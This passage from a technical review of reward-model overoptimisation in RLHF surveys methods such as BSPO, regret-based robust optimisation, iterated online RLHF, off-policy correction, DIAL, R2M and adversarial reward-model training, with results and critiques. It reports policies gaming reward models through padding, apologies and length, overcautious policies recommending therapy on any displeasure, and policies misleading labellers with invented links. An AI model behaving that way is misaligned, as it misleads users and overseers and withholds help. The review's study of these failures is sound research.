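The ensemble prevented most of PPO's decline, but BSPO was the only method that kept improving. This second experiment did not include a tuned KL penalty, the most common safeguard.

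Dai and colleagues describe the added overhead as negligible. The reward model already processes every response, so the only addition is the next-token layer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and representations of 4,096 numbers, that layer has about 131 million parameters, less than 2% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

However, BSPO checks tokens one at a time, so it can miss a response that combines familiar tokens in an unfamiliar way. For example, a padded answer may consist entirely of ordinary sentences. BSPO also doesn't correct the reward model's errors on familiar responses. If apologies appear often in the reward model's data and it scores them too highly, BSPO doesn't stop the policy from apologising.

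### Minimising regret under uncertain scores

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) assumes that the reward model's scores could be wrong by a limited amount and trains the policy to maximise the worst-case reward within that limit. This can be too cautious. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 work on robust regret, standard DRO reached a lower peak gold reward than PPO with no such protection.

They minimise the worst possible regret instead, comparing the policy with the best one for each plausible set of scores:

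$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}_\delta}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_P(\pi')-J_P(\pi)\Big].$$

Here $P$ is a possible distribution of rewards, $J_P$ is a policy's average reward under it, and $\mathcal{U}_\delta$ contains the distributions within a Wasserstein distance of $\delta$ from the learned scores. Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one distribution must move to turn it into another. In the version used for training, this amounts to letting the scores for one prompt change by a total of $\delta$ points. The worst-case regret for that prompt is then

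$$\delta+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i,$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the learned score of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability.

Suppose three responses score 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta$ is 1. Ordinary reward maximisation would always choose the first. Standard DRO splits the probability equally between the first two, because a policy that relies more heavily on either one has more to lose if that response's score is too high. The regret method gives them 60% and 40%, so it still hedges between them but favours the higher-scoring one.

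Wang and colleagues turn this into a small bonus added to the rewards in GRPO. The bonus favours high-scoring responses that the policy rarely gives. On held-out prompts, the best version of the method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for ordinary GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard DRO. The bonus uses responses that GRPO has already sampled, so it requires no additional reward model.

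The method spreads probability across responses without identifying which ones are unfamiliar. The limit $\delta$ applies to all the responses to a prompt together, so the method allows for as much error on a common response as on a bizarre one. Under the exact theory, a very large $\delta$ leads to a uniform distribution over every possible response, which for text would mean random tokens. The reported figures are also peaks found using the gold model, and a developer without such a model could not locate them.

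### Does conservative offline training help later?

Some developers train a policy offline with DPO before continuing with reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, June 2026) claims that a high $\beta$ in the DPO stage makes the reinforcement learning stage less safe. One might expect the reverse, because a high $\beta$ should keep the policy near familiar responses.

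They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$, then continued with reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used an ensemble of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models for the proxy reward and measured true performance by the share of correct answers. Their measure of accumulated reward hacking rose from 31.1 at $\beta=0.31$ to 43.0 at $\beta=1$ and 145.8 at $\beta=2.38$.

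The evidence for a causal effect is weak. Three results would fall in perfect ascending order one time in six by chance, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs. The penalty in the reinforcement learning stage also grew with $\beta$, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that stage from the effect of the offline stage.

The measure of hacking divides the proxy reward by its starting value before comparing it with accuracy, but the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. A one-point rise from an average of 0.01 counts as a hundredfold increase, but it would count as about 10% if every score were 10 points higher. The measure also adds up the gap only when the proxy is ahead, although the proxy was behind for most of the training.

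Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied, which lets it exploit the reward models faster. Their measurements give this little support, since the starting policies' entropy, a measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings. The paper's proposition predicts that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the proof given for it implies that entropy should rise.

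The more conservative policies' responses were closer to the reward models' training data, yet their scores varied slightly more from one reward model to another. This is worth testing in larger experiments. If it holds up, closeness to the training data would only partly indicate whether a score is reliable, at least when a reward model trained on chat scores mathematics.

### Good responses that are new

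All these restraints can block improvements as well as errors. Suppose the response that appears once in 10,000 samples really is 0.2 points better than the rest. The chi-squared penalty holds it to 0.11%, so the policy gains almost nothing. With the KL penalty, the response would reach 69% and the policy would gain 0.14 points. The penalty depends on the response's score and rarity, which are the same whether the score is right or wrong.

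The guarantee for χPO has the same limit. The number of comparisons needed to match another policy grows in proportion to that policy's average probability ratio, which is 2.8 for best-of-five but 2.5 million for the policy that gives the one-in-a-billion response 5% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that even this kind of guarantee is impossible in general if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

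In several experiments, the method was too cautious. Standard DRO did worse than PPO. Dai and colleagues warn that using an ensemble's lowest score can limit performance, since one overly harsh model can rule out a good response. BSPO improved more slowly when they raised the threshold for a supported token from 0.0001 to 0.001, probably because it then rejected some ordinary tokens. Unfamiliar prompts are even harder to handle, because the training data may not support any good response to them.

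Each method therefore has a setting that determines how much to trust the reward model: $\beta$, the weight on the variance, the size of the plausible region or the threshold for a token. Choosing this setting well, like choosing when to stop training, requires some measurement of true quality. Whatever the setting, finding out whether a particular unfamiliar response is good requires a new judgment of that response, because the existing comparisons are consistent with either answer.

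## Can the reward model be kept accurate as the language model changes?

When the policy produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, developers can have labellers compare some of them, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and then continue training the policy. Labelling takes time and money, so researchers have also looked for ways to update the reward model without more of it.

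### New comparisons of the current policy's responses

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected new labels while developing an assistant at Anthropic. They call the method iterated online RLHF, where "online" means that they gathered new human judgments as well as new responses during the project.

They adopted it because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. The models were well calibrated over the usual range of scores. If two responses' scores implied that 73% of people would prefer the first, about 73% did. But for pairs in which both responses scored above a given threshold, accuracy fell as that threshold was raised. In the split-data test described earlier, the two reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that,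 the one used for training gave it higher scores than the one held back for testing.

Lower accuracy doesn't prove that a reward model is miscalibrated, because two excellent responses are harder to tell apart. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be right only 62% of the time when its scores for two responses differ by 0.5. The split-data test is stronger evidence, because both models scored the same responses. Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of high-scoring responses in the training data.

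In each round, they trained the best policy they could and had crowdworkers chat with it, choosing between two responses at every turn. They added these choices to the existing data, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. The helpfulness data came from three kinds of model:

| Source of the responses | Comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
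| Best-of-$n$, usually with $n=16$ | 52,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 67% |

Comparisons of the current policy's responses can be very useful because reward hacking makes an overrated response common, so labellers see it often. In the earlier example, training against a reward model that overrated a bad response raised that response's frequency from one in 10,000 to 69%. About two of 10,000 comparisons of the reference model's responses would include the bad response, while about 43 of just 100 comparisons of the trained policy's responses would pair it with a different one.

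Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the online data to those trained without it. The online policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy with a reward model built from 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, and another with a reward model built from the same number of comparisons drawn equally from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

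This rules out a larger dataset as the explanation, but a third of the mixture came from best-of-$n$ sampling, so the experiment is stronger evidence for collecting comparisons of better responses than for repeating rounds of reinforcement learning. Even with online data, crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward models' predictions as training went on, and Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

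### What to keep between rounds

Adding new comparisons to old ones works only if the reward model can fit both. In the length example, quality peaks at 200 words, and a straight-line reward model trained on comparisons of responses under 100 words has a slope of 0.75. If the policy now writes responses of 200 to 300 words, training on new comparisons alone would give a slope of −0.25, which correctly favours shorter responses.

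If the old and new sets are the same size, the combined slope is about 0.25, so the reward model still scores longer responses higher. It would do so until the new comparisons outnumbered the old by three to one. Discarding the old comparisons corrects the slope for the current policy, but the reward model would then score an empty response above a 200-word one. A reward model that could represent the curve would be more accurate if trained on both sets, because together they show where the peak is.

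Developers also have to decide which policy to start each round of training from. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared several choices in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using simulated preferences. Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, although the gains shrank. Restarting from the original policy each time was robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies trained from other starting points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

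Bai and colleagues likewise trained a new policy in each round. They also let crowdworkers chat with several versions of the policy at once, including versions from different rounds, to keep the responses varied.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues argue that the best reward model for the starting policy is generally not the best one for a later policy. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, therefore retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy is likely to produce. It needs no new labels and continues training the same policy.

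If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight on each comparison's loss is

$$w(x,y_w,y_l)=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

This is the importance ratio from policy training, applied to a pair of responses. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ doesn't depend on which policy wrote them, so it cancels in the ratio. With unlimited comparisons, minimizing the weighted loss gives the best available reward model for the current policy.

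In the length example, suppose the policy has moved from writing up to 100 words to writing between 80 and 100. Importance weighting would lower the slope from 0.75 to 0.55, which is more accurate for those responses. The reward model still couldn't learn that quality peaks at 200 words, because weighting adds no new comparisons and none of the existing ones include responses that long.

Weighting also makes poor use of the comparisons once the current policy differs much from the starting policy. Suppose every response has 50 tokens, and each token is a choice between two words that the starting policy gives equal probability. The table shows how much information remains in 278,496 comparisons, the number Ackermann and colleagues used, as the current policy comes to favour one word. The effective number of comparisons is the total divided by the mean square of the weights.

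| Current policy's probabilities for the two words | KL divergence per response | Mean square of the weights | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 0.25 nats | 2.7 | 103,000 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.0 nats | 50 | 5,500 |
| 65% and 35% | 2.3 nats | 5,500 | 50 |
| 70% and 30% | 4.1 nats | 2.8 million | 0.1 |

Once a policy has moved 4 nats, the dataset is equivalent to less than one comparison. The DPO summarisation policies described earlier moved more than ten times as far.

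Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights in their language model experiments. They first replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the starting policy's probability and 10% of the current policy's, which limits the ratio to 10. They then raise the result to the power 0.001, so the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that is $e^{100}$ times less likely under the current policy than under the starting policy still has a weight of about 0.90. Every comparison counts almost equally, so little of the theoretical correction remains.

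### Results of off-policy correction

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain it after every 100,000 sampled responses. Each time, they also make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and reset the critic. They tested the method on Reddit summaries and on chat prompts with short answers. They used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters to produce the training labels and to compare the results with reference responses.

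| Task and policy | DPO | Ordinary RL | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

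The ordinary runs used GRPO for the largest model and PPO for the others. The gains on summaries were large, while those on chat were 3 or 4 points. Only the first row averages several runs. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, and the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three stages.

The method added little to the running time because most of that time was still spent generating responses. A PPO run with 300,000 responses took 549 minutes on eight GPUs, and the corrected version took 653 minutes, 19% longer. For each new reward model, calculating the weights took about ten minutes and training took 42.

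It is less clear that the corrected reward model caused the improvement. In single runs with Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues changed parts of the method separately:

| Training method | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset critic | 60.0% |
| PPO with a new KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 points of the 12.1-point improvement. The remaining 4.2 points only slightly exceed the variation between runs in the main experiment, where standard deviations were 1.7 to 2.9 points. A weaker KL penalty also improved PPO, but no setting matched the full method.

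The weights showed no clear effect. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4% in no consistent order, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The published ablations don't include a control that retrains the reward model with equal weights and keeps everything else the same, so the gain could come partly from replacing one reward model with another that has different random errors.

A small artificial task supports the theory better. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. Ackermann and colleagues used the exact weights in this task, and the reward model became more accurate near the current policy. Training came close to the best policy after three stages, whereas ordinary PPO stalled.

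### Labels made from the policy's own responses

Reward learning on policy (RLP) generates new responses instead of reweighting old ones. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. They then sample ten responses to each prompt from the policy, use them to retrain the reward model, and train a new policy starting from the original supervised model.

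One version of RLP creates artificial preferences from agreement among the responses. Another model sorts the ten responses into groups with the same meaning. If the largest group contains at least half of them, RLP labels the highest-scoring response in that group as preferred and a random response from another group as rejected. Otherwise, it skips the prompt.

This assumes that the most common answer is usually the best, which is reasonable for a question with one correct answer. For example, the policy could answer "Paris" eight times out of ten. But agreement is much weaker evidence of which of two essays people would enjoy more, and the method tends to skip open-ended prompts because the responses to them differ in meaning.

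Lang and colleagues compared the artificial labels with those of a simulated annotator, a set of prompted language models. The labels matched 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the existing reward model's rankings of two responses and 50% for guessing. The preferred responses were longer, averaging 510 characters against 449 for the rejected ones, so the new data could reinforce a bias towards length.

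Even these weak labels seemed to help. On AlpacaFarm, the win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 55.1% with PPO to 57.4% with RLP in human evaluations, and from 46.8% to 50.2% with simulated judges. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, however, RLP beat PPO in only one of four experiments. On summaries with Pythia 1B, it averaged 57.1% compared with PPO's 62.9%, and its results varied widely between runs.

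The other version of RLP trains the reward model's internal representations to keep what two responses to the same prompt have in common and discard what differs. It creates no labels. Discarding the differences could help the reward model ignore superficial wording, but the two responses may also differ in quality, which the reward model has to detect. This version's human win rate on AlpacaFarm was 56.5%.

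### Matching unlabelled responses to labelled ones

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) treats the problem as domain adaptation, in which a model trained on labelled examples of one kind must work on unlabelled examples of another. In RLHF, the labelled examples are the original comparisons and the unlabelled ones are the current policy's responses.

DIAL adds a second output to the reward model, called a domain critic, which is unrelated to PPO's critic. It learns to give different scores to the two sets of responses. The reward model's main network learns representations that make the sets hard to tell apart, while its usual output continues to learn from the human comparisons. If the two sets have similar representations, the model may be able to apply the preferences it learned on one to the other.

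The supporting theorem limits the error on the unlabelled set, $\epsilon_T$, using the error on the labelled set, $\epsilon_S$:

$$\epsilon_T\le\epsilon_S+\tfrac12 K\,W_1.$$

Here $K$ limits how quickly the reward can change between similar responses, and $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. This gives useful guidance only if similar responses deserve similar judgments in both sets. The length example breaks that condition because people prefer the longer response in the original set but the shorter one in the policy's set. A network could match the policy's 200- to 300-word responses to the original ones of up to 100 words and still favour the longer response in each pair.

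Wu and Choudhury recognise that DIAL can match the wrong features. It works best where preferences stay the same and only the form changes. They trained reward models on English answers to legal questions and tested them on Korean translations. Ordinary training reached 60% accuracy and DIAL reached 68%, close to the 69% from training on labelled Korean data.

DIAL was much less effective when the task changed. When a reward model trained on short fragments of student essays was tested on full essays of 200 to 600 words, its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human grades. DIAL raised this to 0.58, but training on graded full essays gave 0.86. Policies often produce longer responses as they train, so this change from short to long text may be the more relevant comparison for RLHF.

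In a small RLHF test, DIAL adapted the reward model after each round of PPO, using new responses from the policy. The policy had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions that might be harmful. Its true performance improved faster than with a fixed reward model and was better on held-out questions. Each question has a correct decision, and the rule for it stays the same throughout training, so the test doesn't show that DIAL can detect when a style has gone from helpful to excessive.

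### Using the policy's internal state

Huang and colleagues documented the case of endless apologies in their work on R2M. In this method, the reward model receives the policy's hidden states for a response as well as its text. An added attention layer combines these states with the reward model's own representation. At first the score depends entirely on the reward model's own representation, and the influence of the policy's states grows during training.

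Huang and colleagues found that the policy's hidden states were more similar for responses with the same human label than for responses with different labels, especially in the deeper layers. These states could therefore give the reward model useful features that it lacks. The features come from what the policy has already learned, so they don't include people's judgments of its new responses.

After each policy update, R2M also trains the reward model's attention layer and final scoring layer, leaving the rest frozen to save computation. In each group of responses, it labels the highest-scoring one as preferred over the lowest-scoring one. These labels come from the reward model's own scores, so they can preserve its mistakes. For example, if the model wrongly gives an apology the highest score, the apology is labeled as the preferred response.

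Self-labelling also makes the reward model more confident. Suppose it scores one response 1 point higher than another, which means it predicts that 73% of people would choose the first. If that prediction is right, training on people's comparisons would keep the gap at 1. R2M labels the first response as preferred every time, so training widens the gap. Another part of R2M's loss increases the differences between scores in a group. It is there because the policy's responses become more alike late in training and often get nearly identical scores. Some of the differences it increases may be real, but others will be noise.

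Huang and colleagues report that R2M raised win rates on AlpacaEval by 5.2% to 8.0%, or 2.9% to 6.1% after correcting for length, compared with the same reinforcement learning algorithm alone. On Reddit summaries, the improvement was 6.3%. These results suggest that the policy's hidden states are useful for scoring. However, R2M has no way to learn that people dislike a new kind of response if their dislike is unexpected.

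### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

In adversarial training, developers look for the reward model's mistakes before an ordinary policy exploits them. They search for bad responses that score highly, add them to the training data as rejected responses and retrain the reward model. They can then repeat the search on the new model.

Bai and colleagues give an example of the kind of mistake such a search needs to find. They wrote two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work, one saying that the writer didn't know and the other giving a fluent explanation with several errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models strongly preferred the second answer. They had been trained only on model-generated responses, so this human-written answer was probably unlike their training data.

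In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin and colleagues automate the search for responses that the target reward model scores highly but that are unfamiliar and of low quality. They use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to find these responses, which they identify using disagreement between reward models. The policy found such responses even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Adding them to the reward models' training data made the models more robust and subsequent RLHF more stable.

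The method needs no new human labels because it assumes that an unusual response on which reward models disagree is probably bad. When this assumption holds, the method corrects errors that random sampling would rarely reveal, but labelling a good response as rejected teaches the reward model a new mistake. As with ensembles, the search can also miss errors that all the reward models share. Having people check the responses it finds would address both problems for those responses, but would require more labelling.

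### Variety, cost and mistaken judgments

New labels are most informative when the two responses being compared differ. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, and Bai and colleagues worried that this would limit the diversity of their data. In the earlier example, 43% of comparisons were informative when the policy gave the bad response 69% of the time. If it gave that response 99.9% of the time, only 0.2% of comparisons would compare it with a different response. Taking one response from the current policy and the other from an earlier version would make the responses differ more often.

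The same problem can occur without complete collapse. In the length example, suppose a developer wants to find out whether extra length helps or hurts around 250 words. If responses vary between 200 and 300 words, the estimated slope reaches twice its standard error after about 1,500 comparisons. If they vary only between 245 and 255 words, it takes about 150,000, because a range a tenth as wide provides a hundredth of the information per comparison.

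Human labels also arrive slowly compared with policy updates. Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 online comparisons at about 4,400 a week. At two minutes per comparison, that is nearly 150 hours of work a week. Ackermann and colleagues' complete PPO run took about nine hours, so a policy can start producing responses well outside the reward model's training data before people have compared many of them.

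More comparisons won't help if labellers answer the wrong question. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful response in conversations about harmful requests, to explore how their models could be made to misbehave. The conversation then continued from that response, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply after the first turn. Earlier in the project, many policies had learned to be overly cautious, for example by recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the training data, while their helpfulness still had room to improve.

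Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly resolved this. Bai and colleagues also planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best response to a harmful request, which would give the reward model examples of good refusals. None of the 22,000 online comparisons were of this kind, so the weekly updates gave the reward model no new information about how to refuse well.

Labellers can also choose the worse response when they are asked the right question, and a policy trained on their approval may become better at misleading them. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, and the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If the policy learns to include such links and labellers keep choosing them, the reward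 model will learn from each new round of comparisons to score invented links highly.
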